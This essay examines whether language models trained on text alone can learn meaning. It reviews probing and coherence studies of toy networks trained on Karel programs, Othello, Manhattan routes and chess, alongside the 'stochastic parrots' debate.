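Programs are a better test of Bender and Koller's argument than Othello. An Othello position is not much like the meaning of a sentence, but Bender and Koller themselves say what the meaning of a program is. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a network on programs in Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s for steering a robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. They used an eight-by-eight grid and five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They left out loops and conditions, so a program is a list of operations, each of which produces one new state.

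Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text lists the five starting grids and the five final grids, with one token per grid square, followed by the program. The states in between never appear. The researchers then trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch to predict the next token in these texts.

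The network was tested by having it write programs for 10,000 new sets of starting and final grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. During the first half of training, only about 10% of the programs worked, and at one stage the network answered every request with the same nine "pick up a marker" operations. In the next quarter its programs became much more varied, but the success rate reached only 25%. Most of the improvement came in the last quarter.

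Jin and Rinard tested whether the network kept track of what the robot would do. They trained probes to read from its activations, as it wrote each operation, which way the robot would face, where it would be relative to its starting point, and whether it would face an obstacle. They scored each probe by the geometric mean of its three accuracies. The final score was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3% for a probe with two. During the second half of training, the scores and the share of programs that worked rose closely together.

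As with Othello, the probe might be working out the program's states itself from a mere record of the grids and operations. Jin and Rinard controlled for this by keeping the network's activations the same and changing what the operations mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the other, all five operations get new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moves the robot forward. They reran the programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the resulting states from the old activations. If the activations held only a record of the text, a probe should learn one set of meanings about as easily as another.

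| Score of the probe (%) | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The probes did better with the real meanings in every case. The margin is small when left and right swap, which is expected even if the network represents the real states, because a probe can read the real path and reflect it. When all five meanings change, the drop is between 6 and 12 points. This might be because a robot with reassigned operations is harder to track, and Jin and Rinard acknowledge that some sets of programs may be easier under one set of meanings than another. However, the linear probe's margin grew as the network got better at writing programs, which counts against this explanation. That link was weak for the probe with two hidden layers when all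 five meanings had changed.

The scores also show how much a powerful probe can learn on its own. A probe with two hidden layers reached 76.1% on states that there was no reason to expect the network to represent. Jin and Rinard conclude only that the probe's own learning cannot explain a statistically significant part of the original score, which is a fair reading of the table.

Jin and Rinard also checked whether the network might be recalling states from its training data. Every training program had at least six operations, so no training text contained the result of running only the first five or fewer. The probes could still read the states at those early stages. A probe with two hidden layers gave the robot's position correctly 93.3% of the time after one operation and 74.9% after five, a steady decline that looks like errors accumulating as the network follows the program step by step.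 Another result suggests some recall: the linear probe's accuracy on the robot's direction jumped from 51.5% after five operations to 59.9% after six, where the training texts begin to include results. Jin and Rinard think the network partly recalls states and partly works them out step by step.

Despite the name "semantic probing interventions", Jin and Rinard's controls altered the labels for the probes and nothing inside the network. The Othello researchers altered their network's activations and observed different moves. The Karel experiment is therefore good evidence that the network represents the robot's states, but the only evidence that it uses those representations is a correlation between them and its success at writing programs.

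### Whether inputs and outputs are form

Bender and Koller stipulated in their Java thought experiment that the model would see no sample inputs or outputs, but Jin and Rinard preceded every Karel program with five of each. The Karel experiment therefore tests the case that Bender and Koller had already conceded, in which code comes with unit tests.

It does contradict the condition they attached to this concession, that a human developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard trained an off-the-shelf transformer on next-token prediction alone. Nothing in the network marked some tokens as grids and others as operations, or indicated that a program connects one grid to another. The network had to learn this from the order of the tokens.

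A sceptic can answer that the researchers moved this help from the network to the data. Every text had the same layout, and every program was correct for the grids before it. If "form" means a sequence of tokens, the grids are form, and the network learned part of the meaning of Karel from form. If it means text that carries no information about its subject, the grids are not form, but neither is much of what people publish. Programmers post code with its output, and textbooks include exercises with solutions. On this narrower definition, step 2 of the argument fails for models trained on the web, although web text is far less orderly than the Karel data.

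Jin and Rinard also ran a test closer to the one with Java. They replaced all the final grids with empty ones, gave the network a program it had not generated, and probed for the robot's current state. Training had included no such inputs. The probes scored 60.5%, 79.8% and 82.5%, from least to most powerful. The scores fell to 51.5%, 64.7% and 77.7% when all five meanings were reassigned, but they hardly changed when left and right were swapped, so this result is less secure than the main one. Unlike the Java test, this one did not require the network to report the program's output, and the network had been trained on texts that included final grids.

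In this respect the Othello network is a purer case than the Karel network, because its training data never described a position. But every move in a training game is legal, so each one gives the learner indirect evidence about the board at that point, just as a passing unit test gives it evidence about the code being checked.

### What a learner can infer from assertions

Merrill and colleagues asked how far such signals could take a learner in theory. They studied assertions, statements that two expressions have the same value, like the line `assert x == 3` in a Python program. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to be true, so a large body of code reveals something about what expressions mean. To find the limits of this kind of learning, Merrill and colleagues gave the learner more help than any real text could. It may ask an oracle about any two expressions e and e′ in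 a context κ, where the context is the text on either side:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

After a finite number of queries to the oracle, the learner has to produce a representation μ(e) of each expression e. It succeeds if a separate procedure, without access to the oracle, can determine from μ(e), μ(e′) and the context whether e and e′ have the same value in that context. Only the class the language belongs to is specified in advance, and the learner has to succeed for every language in that class. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation.

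Their first theorem is positive and applies to strongly transparent languages, in which the value of an expression never depends on its context. In simple arithmetic, for example, 2+6 is 8 wherever it occurs. To represent an expression e, the learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order and use assertions to check whether each one has the same value as e. The search must end, because it will reach e itself if nothing earlier matches. The learner then uses the position of the first match as its representation. Both 2+6 and 4+4 first match the string "8", so they get the same representation. The learner can therefore identify exactly which expressions are equal without any information that 8 is the number of legs on a spider. Assertions can thus be enough for emulation, but this does not answer Bender and Koller's point about reference.

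The second theorem is negative. Merrill and colleagues constructed a class of languages, based on Python, that differ only in the value of a hidden constant M, which may be any natural number or infinity. For each number n, one program prints whether n is less than M, and another prints "True". The learner has to determine when the two programs agree.

Suppose that M is infinite. The learner asks about various values of n, and the oracle always answers that the two programs agree. The learner has to stop at some point, so let N be the largest value it has asked about. If M had been N + 1, the oracle would have given the same answers, and the learner would have built the same representations. But for values of n above N, the programs agree if M is infinite and disagree if M is N + 1, so the learner must be wrong in one of the two cases. The argument works for any finite set of questions, so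 no strategy for choosing them can avoid the problem.

This is a real impossibility result, but it relies on demanding conditions. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n cannot exceed some maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of a million. Their definition also leaves no room for error, though most people would say a programmer who sometimes misreads a line of Python still understands Python. The result also does not apply if the learner knows M from the start.

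In Othello, a move's effect on the board depends on the moves before it, so the language of move lists is not strongly transparent in any obvious way, yet a network learned to track the board. This is consistent with the negative theorem, which proves that every learner fails on one class of context-dependent languages but leaves open whether others can be learned. Othello has a finite board and fixed rules, and the researchers accepted a small error rate. Jin and Rinard say that their Karel experiment does not satisfy the theorem's strong assumptions either.

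Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect English to be, if anything, harder to emulate than code, because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text. Potts, Icard and colleagues left the same question open in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They find it far from obvious that models of this kind could ever achieve understanding on their own, but they know of no definitive reason why they could not.

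### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrots" has become far better known than the argument about form and meaning. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mainly about the harms of large language models, including the biases they absorb from their training data. The phrase appears in a passage explaining why people see meaning in machine-produced text. People interpret language by picturing who wrote it and what that person wanted to convey, and they do this by habit even when there is no such person.

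In the passage, Bender, Gebru and colleagues write that text from a language model is not grounded in communicative intent, in any model of the world or in any model of the reader's state of mind. "It can't have been," they write, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and the machine has no ability to do that. A few sentences later, they describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot." The paper's title comes from this description. Earlier in the paper, they cite Bender and Koller for the claim that models have access only to form.

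The words "It can't have been" introduce an impossibility claim, the kind of claim a toy network can refute. The reason given concerns communication, but the conclusion also covers models of the world. Othello-GPT's training data did not include sharing thoughts with a listener, and the network cannot do so, but its moves depend on an internal model of the board. A lack of communication in the training data therefore does not rule out a model of what the data are about. The inference is more plausible for communicative intent and the reader's state of mind, and the Othello result does not test it there.

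The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio went through the passage sentence by sentence in October 2026. Salvaggio (2026) notes that one could easily rebut the stated reason by pointing out that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with someone. He answers that the data preserve the surface of these exchanges but not the intent behind them. He also grants that a language model's text is grounded in a model of "its own world", a closed system that does not reflect the state of the world outside. Someone who reads the passage this way can accept the Othello experiments in full, because an Othello board is a closed world of this kind.

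The description of language models as systems that stitch sequences together is a claim about how existing models produce text. It could be true of GPT-3, the leading model at the time, even if the reason given for it were bad. Othello-GPT doesn't fit the description well, but researchers would have had to examine GPT-3 itself to find out whether it did.

Others have turned the phrase into an empirical hypothesis that language models work only by surface statistics and have no internal model of anything. Othello-GPT refutes this hypothesis as a claim about every network trained on next-token prediction, but is only slight evidence against it as a claim about most large models on most subjects. The two versions are easy to confuse. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, treats the phrase as a technical claim and calls it "either irrelevant or completely wrong in every detail". *Hunting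 Undead Stochastic Parrots* says that the critique has been refuted on some interpretations but is still valid on others, and that the confusion persists because nobody defined the critique clearly.

Two of the paper's authors returned to the phrase in 2026. Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell, who questioned the Othello probes) published a post in March titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". In May, Bender wrote that the phrase is neither an argument nor an empirical hypothesis. *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview with her, had discussed it as a metaphor. If the phrase is only a metaphor, no experiment could refute it, although people can still ask whether it is apt. It would also give no reason to think that language models lack world models.

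Her clarification applies only to the phrase, however. The sentence that begins "It can't have been, because" does state an argument, and so does her whole 2020 paper with Koller. She has not given up the premise that the sentence and the paper share. In February 2026 she told El País, in *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), that language has both form and meaning, and that language models manipulate only the form.

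## How complete the toy networks' world models are

Othello-GPT refutes the claim that string prediction could never produce a world model, but only for the kind of world model it has. A sceptic can accept that the network encodes the discs and still doubt that it treats the same position consistently, or that it could use the board for anything except choosing the next move. Since 2024, several groups have tested toy networks for these properties, with mixed results.

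### Four grades

| Grade | What has to be true of the network | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A simple probe can read the state from its activations | Probes, compared with the same probes on an untrained network |
| Used | Its predictions depend on the encoded state | Interventions on the activations |
| Coherent | It treats two sequences alike if they lead to the same state, and differently if they lead to different states | Comparing the continuations it allows after each sequence |
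| Carried over | It draws on the state when it learns a new task | Further training on tasks that depend on the state |

A network could meet a higher grade without having met every lower one. Tests of coherence, for example, use only a network's outputs, so a network could pass them even if nobody had found the state in its activations.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property. The first two criteria correspond to the grades "decodable" and "used". Harding offers the three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation,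 not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

It takes little for a network to carry information about a world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which takes Othello-GPT as its main example of such a network, compares this to the way smoke carries information about fire.

Harding includes misrepresentation because a representation should help explain failures as well as successes. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One might explain the mistake by saying that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb, but this explanation works only if its activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps the criteria of information and use but drops misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

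Othello-GPT seems to qualify either way. After an intervention, its activations encode a black disc on a square where the moves have put a white one, and it chooses moves that fit this incorrect board. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, repeated the probes and interventions and again steered the network almost perfectly. Harding's criteria don't require coherence or success on new tasks, so a network could lack both and still represent the board.

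### A counter on five squares

A small example shows what coherence involves. A counter starts on square 1 of a row of five. At each step it moves left (L), moves right (R) or stays put (S). It cannot move left from square 1 or right from square 5. This is a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states (here, the five squares) and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each state and move.

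The sequences R and RRL both leave the counter on square 2, so the same continuations are legal after each. A network makes a compression error if it treats the two sequences differently, for example by allowing RRR after one but not the other.

The sequence R ends on square 2, and RR ends on square 3. All three moves are legal from both squares, so looking one move ahead can't distinguish the two states. But of the two squares, only square 3 allows the continuation LL, and only square 2 allows RRR. A network that allowed the same continuations after both sequences would be making a distinction error.

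According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, any two states of the smallest automaton for a language differ in at least one legal continuation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built two tests on this theorem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They also proved that a model that is right about every possible next token after every legal sequence has recovered the whole automaton. A model that is only nearly right may not have recovered it. In the example with the counter, a network whose top prediction is always S never makes an illegal choice, yet it doesn't track the counter. In Vafa and colleagues' version of Connect-4, which has seven columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

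For their tests, a network "allows" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above some threshold ε, usually 0.01. Let s₁ and s₂ be sequences that lead to states q₁ and q₂. Write L(q) for the continuations that are truly legal from q, and A(s) for those the network allows after s. The true boundary B contains the shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, such as LL for squares 3 and 2. The network's boundary B′ contains the shortest continuations that it allows after s₁ but not after s₂. Then

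recall = |B ∩ (A(s₁) \ A(s₂))| / |B|,

precision = |B′ ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |B′|.

The distinction test measures both recall, the share of real differences that the network reproduces, and precision, the share of the network's differences that are real. In the compression test, both sequences lead to the same state, so any difference in how the network treats them is an error. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations that the network allowed after one sequence and checked whether it also allowed them after the other. A single mismatch gave the pair a score of zero.

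### Othello and Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues trained and to new networks trained on routes through Manhattan. A perfect score is 1.

| Network and training data | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
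| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The Othello network trained on random games, which is the best-known existence proof, passes almost perfectly. Its compression test used boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached. These boards must therefore have come mostly from early play, but the continuations ran to the end of the game.

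The network trained on championship games fails badly, and a more practical test confirms this. Vafa and colleagues let each network choose moves but sometimes replaced its choice with a random legal move. When they did this 10% of the time, the network trained on random games still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, while the championship network completed 5%. Even when they did it 1% of the time, the championship network completed only 66%.

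The championship network's poor compression score is partly excusable. Two expert games can reach the same position by different routes, and the route may give some clue about who is playing and what they will do next. A good predictor of human games should therefore sometimes treat the two differently. But this does not excuse the illegal moves after substitutions. The cause is harder to identify because the two networks were trained on different kinds of games and different amounts of data, about 110,000 games for the championship network and 20 million for the other.

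For Manhattan, the researchers started from the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. They generated routes on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One dataset contained 2.9 million shortest paths. Another had 31 million paths that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks. The networks had either 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters.

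These networks did very well by the usual measures. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe on their activations correctly identified the current intersection 91 to 99% of the time. They produced valid routes for at least 96% of new origin-destination pairs, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers then drew the street map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route required it. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate and drew a map from those routes. That map was much closer to the real one.

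These flaws mattered most for the networks trained on shortest paths. When the researchers replaced 10% of the directions with random legal turns, the network trained on exact shortest paths reached the destination by a valid route only 8% of the time. The network trained on random walks did so 100% of the time, and 97% of the time when they replaced half the directions.

Defenders can reply that an imperfect map is still a map, which is persuasive for the random-walk network. It fails the compression test for half of the states but can nearly always find its way after a detour, so the test is stricter than navigation requires. Its score also depends on the threshold. With ε at one in ten thousand, compression rises to 0.79 while precision and recall stay at 1.00 and 0.97. Lowering ε to one in a million raises compression to 0.99, but recall falls to 0.11 because the network then allows almost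 anything. The reply is much weaker for the network trained on shortest paths, which often gets lost after a single wrong turn. With ε at one in ten thousand, its compression, precision and recall are 0.36, 0.29 and 0.29. The location can be decoded from all three Manhattan networks, but only the one trained on random walks is even roughly coherent. Nobody edited the encoded location in these experiments, so they don't show whether the networks use it.

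### Chess against an opponent that sets traps

The tests above sample pairs of sequences. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, instead searched for the sequences most likely to make a network choose an illegal move. They call a network sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single illegal move shows that a network is not sound.

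The researchers trained 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters each, on six datasets with four training methods. Three datasets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Two of the training methods were ordinary next-token prediction and a variant in which the network learned to predict all the legal moves at once. The other two added a board probe to each of these, so that the network also learned to report the position.

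An adversary played White against each network, making only legal moves, and won if the network replied with an illegal one. The most effective adversary tried each of its legal moves and chose the one that led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Each network played 1,000 games, starting from different ten-move openings in its training data.

None of the 24 networks was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. But the adversary forced an illegal move in 97.2% of games against the network trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games. Even an opponent that played random legal moves succeeded in 67.3% of games.

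The network trained on Lichess games looked much better. The adversary beat it in just under 39% of games, and random moves beat it in 10.7%. But when the games began with 30 random moves by each player, these figures rose to 86.4% and 49.5%. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that a network trained on skilled play tends to steer the game back towards familiar positions, which hides its mistakes until someone stops it.

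The chess results differ from those for Othello and Manhattan, where the networks trained on random sequences were more coherent. In chess, the network trained on Lichess games held up better than the one trained on 10 million random games, even after openings it had never seen. The Lichess network had more games to learn from, but when each network was trained on 500,000 games, a random opponent still beat the one trained on random games more often (95.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the one trained on Lichess games). Random training data let a network see unusual states, but evidently do not guarantee that it will learn the rules.

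The success rates also make the networks look worse than they are, because each one covers a whole game. If a game gives the network 70 chances to go wrong, a 5% error rate per move lets the adversary win 97% of the time. People who know the rules of chess sometimes make illegal moves too, which doesn't mean they have no idea where the pieces are. Soundness is a reasonable requirement for a system that must never fail, but the Othello researchers claimed much less. Li and colleagues themselves reported a small share of illegal moves.

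Balogh and Jelasity also examined whether the networks use the board at all, and the results are more troubling for defenders. One adversary chose moves to make the board probe as inaccurate as possible. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, it provoked an illegal move in 54.1% of games, fewer than an opponent that moved at random. Only 14% of those illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. The rest were illegal even on the board that the network's own activations encoded. The researchers also found that changes to the activations that would improve the probe's answer were almost unrelated to changes that would improve the predicted move. They conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board plays no causal role in prediction.

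This is weaker evidence than the Othello interventions. The probes read the last layer, where the network has finished nearly all its computation and only has to turn the result into probabilities. The network might use the board in earlier layers and then keep a copy that no longer affects its output. Editing the board in a middle layer, as the Othello researchers did, would be a more direct test. Probes can decode the board from these chess networks, and the networks play coherently in most ordinary games, but it is uncertain whether they use the board that the probes found.

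Many of the networks that learned to predict all the legal moves also became suddenly unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence that the networks lack an abstract representation of the board, since the rules of chess do not change at move 151. But a network of this design has a separate learned marker for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusted the markers for later places. The errors may come from these untrained markers rather than from a failure to track the board.

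### A collection of local rules

A network can get the board right without computing it in a way a person would recognise as following the game's rules. In mid-2024, students in a training programme with Neel Nanda examined how Othello-GPT works out which discs are where. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes two of the rules they found in individual neurons. One neuron marks B4 as empty if B4 does not come before A4 in the list of moves. Another marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

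The rule about A4 is right whenever the new disc has captured B4 and C4 by trapping them between itself and a disc on D4. The discs on B4, C4 and D4 then all belong to the player who has just moved, so they are "yours" to the player whose turn it is. If the move instead captured discs in a different direction and left that row unchanged, the rule may give the wrong answer, and other rules have to outweigh it. The students conjectured that Othello-GPT combines a great many such heuristics instead of running one short algorithm.

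Melanie Mitchell thinks Othello-GPT is more like Ptolemy's astronomy than like an orrery. An orrery is a mechanical model whose parts move as the solar system does, so one can use it to answer many questions. Ptolemy's astronomy added circles upon circles until its predictions were about right. She considers Othello-GPT mostly accurate but too specific to adapt to, say, a ten-by-ten board. She adds that people themselves probably rely on a mixture of abstract models and heuristics.

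The students' analysis concerns how the network computes the board, and they agreed that its activations contain the board state. Since the network has to work out the position in parallel, it is not surprising that it uses many local rules. Even a textbook program for finding legal moves would look like a collection of local checks if someone wrote out every step for every square. Whatever errors the individual rules make, the compression score of 0.98 shows that together they give consistent results in nearly all the cases tested. The original claim was also limited. In his blog post about linear probes, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda said that the network had learned to compute the full board state and that researchers could intervene on it, but he did not say that it used a short or general method.

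Although the network relies on heuristics, its board representation can still be decoded, is still used by the network and is largely coherent. But the heuristics are a reason to doubt that the network could use this representation for a new task, since a large set of rules tuned to predicting moves may not help much with anything else.

### Learning something new about the board

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this directly. They reasoned that a network's assumptions show in how it generalises from a few examples. If a network represents Othello games as board positions and learns to label one list of moves 1, it should give the same label to any other list that leads to the same position.

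They assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random and drew up 100 small datasets in this way, each with 100 labelled move lists. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and recorded its predictions for other lists. Let m(x) be the label that a retrained copy gives to list x. The two scores are based on

respecting state = Pr[m(x) = m(x′)], for lists x and x′ that lead to the same board,

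distinguishing state = 1 − Pr[m(x) = m(x′)], for lists that lead to different boards,

with both rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Their transformer had learned from 20 million Othello games, and its top move was legal 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.703 for respecting state and 0.624 for distinguishing state, while a transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843. By this measure, the training had given the network no tendency to rely on the state of the board. In the four other architectures they tried, training on Othello raised the score for respecting state but lowered the score for distinguishing it.

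Part of the explanation seems to be that the networks group boards by their legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing two different boards was 0.458 when they had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they didn't. The researchers also retrained another type of network, Mamba, to report the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the board it reported frequently matched those on the real one. It had recovered enough of the board to predict moves, which was all it had originally been trained to do.

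Random labels are an odd thing to learn, though. Othello-GPT encodes each square separately, so two boards that differ by one disc have similar encodings, and a network that learns from 100 examples will tend to give them the same label. This would lower its score for distinguishing boards even if it encoded every board perfectly. The failure to treat identical boards alike is harder to explain away.

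Vafa and colleagues also tried more natural tasks, and the earlier training helped with these. Transformers identified which colour had more discs on the board with 95.6% accuracy if they had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% if they had not. For whether Black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. All five architectures improved on all three tasks of this kind. The networks clearly carry over something useful about the game, although these results do not show that it is the board itself. Taken together, the experiments still rule out the strongest version of the fourth grade, in which the board guides whatever the network learns next.

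The same paper describes a more dramatic failure in physics. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the paths of planets in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)). To make the task easier, the researchers had given the network two correct forces from every test orbit, so that it only had to work out the effect of distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

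Yet the network could predict orbits without representing force. Planets in the main simulations did not affect one another, so each followed an ellipse around its sun. Johannes Kepler described such ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The researchers acknowledge that their test can only compare a network with a world model chosen in advance. They showed that this network does not generalise as Newton's laws would require, but it may still have a workable model of the shapes of orbits.

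## Whether toy networks are a fair sample of language models

Even a toy network that met all four grades perfectly would be only one network trained on one game, and a claim about chatbots would need some reason to expect other networks to resemble it. Similarly, a survey of bus passengers in one town may describe those passengers very well, bus passengers elsewhere fairly well, and motorists poorly.

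A sample's reference class is the population that researchers take it to represent. Othello-GPT belongs to many such classes, including eight-layer transformers trained on random Othello games, networks trained on board games, and all networks trained to predict the next token. It is very good evidence about the narrowest of these classes and weaker evidence about each wider one.

### What makes two networks alike

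Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers who study the inner workings of language models lack clear principles for choosing a reference class. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. Two copies of Othello-GPT can differ only in their starting weights, whereas Othello-GPT and a chatbot differ in all three.

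It is also unclear what should count as finding the same thing in two networks. Trott lists five ways in which parts of different networks might correspond: they might do the same job (function), form at the same stage of training (development), lie at the same depth (position), connect to other parts in the same way (relation), or occupy the same region of weight or activation space (configuration). A typical-case claim about world models needs only functional correspondence. A language model could track the characters in a story quite differently from how Othello-GPT tracks discs and still have a world model.

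Trott tried out these axes on about the easiest population available, the Pythia models, a family of English language models released for research. He used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each size that differed in their random seed. He looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token. An attention head is a component that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens, and Trott scored each head h on a sentence of n tokens by

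R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ A_h(i, i − 1),

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of the head's attention at token i that goes to the token just before it.

Heads with high scores appeared at around the thousandth training step, or two billion tokens, in all four sizes. One curve fitted to all 36 networks accounted for 95% of the variation in their highest scores over training. The location of these heads was less consistent, since they formed in layer 3 in some of the smallest networks and in layer 4 in others. Larger networks developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

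So a finding about when a component forms may carry over to another network even if a finding about where it forms does not. But these networks were trained on the same data and had closely related architectures, and looking one token back helps predict almost any text. Trott acknowledges that the reference class is narrow, and that he measured where the heads attend without testing what they contribute to predictions. He adds that existing models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and researchers build them for their own purposes.

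Othello-GPT differs from a web-trained model much more than one Pythia model differs from another. At least six differences between Othello-GPT and a web-trained model could affect whether a world model forms.

| Difference | Othello-GPT, random games | Web-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of states | Random play reaches all kinds of positions | People write mostly about situations that interest them |
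| Number of worlds | One game | Thousands of subjects in the same training data |
| Hidden state | The moves determine the whole board | Text leaves most of a situation unstated |
| Data per rule | 20 million games for a few rules | Plentiful for some subjects, scarce for most |
| False text | No illegal moves | Mistakes, lies, fiction and disputes |
| Further training | None | Usually trained further to follow instructions |

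### Human games instead of random ones

Random play takes a network into strange positions, where a shortcut that works only in ordinary positions makes its predictions less accurate. Human text covers fewer unusual situations, so training on it does less to favor rules that hold in them. This difference counts against extending the Othello result to web-trained models. The championship network's poor results seem to confirm this, though it also had far fewer games to learn from.

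Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the shortage of games was the cause. He trained two chess networks, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the championship set. The networks read each game one character at a time, in notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned only to predict the next character. They made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of their games, every game had become a sequence of moves not found in the training data by the tenth turn.

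Linear probes on the 16-layer network identified the contents of a square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information about the board, Karvonen found a piece that it was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece from its activations. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board with the piece removed from 40.5% to 92.0%. The unedited share was low mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. The edits were less clean than those in Othello, and removing one pawn also made the probe less certain about other pawns.

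The board was easiest to read at the sixth layer of the eight-layer network and the twelfth layer of the sixteen-layer one, both three-quarters of the way through. Cao and colleagues read Othello-GPT's board after the fifth of its eight layers because the reading is accurate there.

Karvonen's edits also help to explain why the decoded board seemed to play no causal role in the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity studied. Their probes read the last layer. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in his 8-layer network, 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board after an edit to the fifth layer, compared with 42.5% after an edit to the last layer and 41.0% with no edit. A network can evidently depend on its board in the middle layers and still carry a copy in the last layer that has little effect on its moves.

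Karvonen's networks show that a network can form and use a world model without random training data. They don't show that too few games held back the championship Othello network, because Karvonen changed the game and the notation as well as the amount of data.

They also do not show that human games are enough to learn the rules for every position. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million human games and tested them on random ones. The networks were trained to output the state of the game after every move, not to predict moves, so a training objective that fails to reward tracking the board cannot explain their errors. An output counted as correct only if it was right about all 64 squares and 11 other items, such as castling rights and the move number.

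The largest networks, of four different designs, got 99.95% to 99.99% of states right in new human games and 96.60% to 99.03% in random games cut to the same lengths. Their error rates were many times higher on these unfamiliar games, but they still got nearly every state right. Full-length random games were harder, and one design fell to 61.19%. The move counters may explain part of that fall, since long games contain high numbers that were rare in training, and one wrong counter makes the whole state count as wrong. Limited coverage seems to leave weak spots in a network's world model rather than prevent the network from forming one.

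### How much data each rule gets

Twenty million Othello games contain about 1.2 billion moves, and the rules of Othello fit in a paragraph. Few subjects on the web have nearly this much text per rule. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) show how much the amount of training data matters in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven kinds of language model on between 2,000 and about 24 million random Othello games and measured how often a model's top predicted move was illegal. They trained two versions of each kind, one starting from random weights and one already trained on human language.

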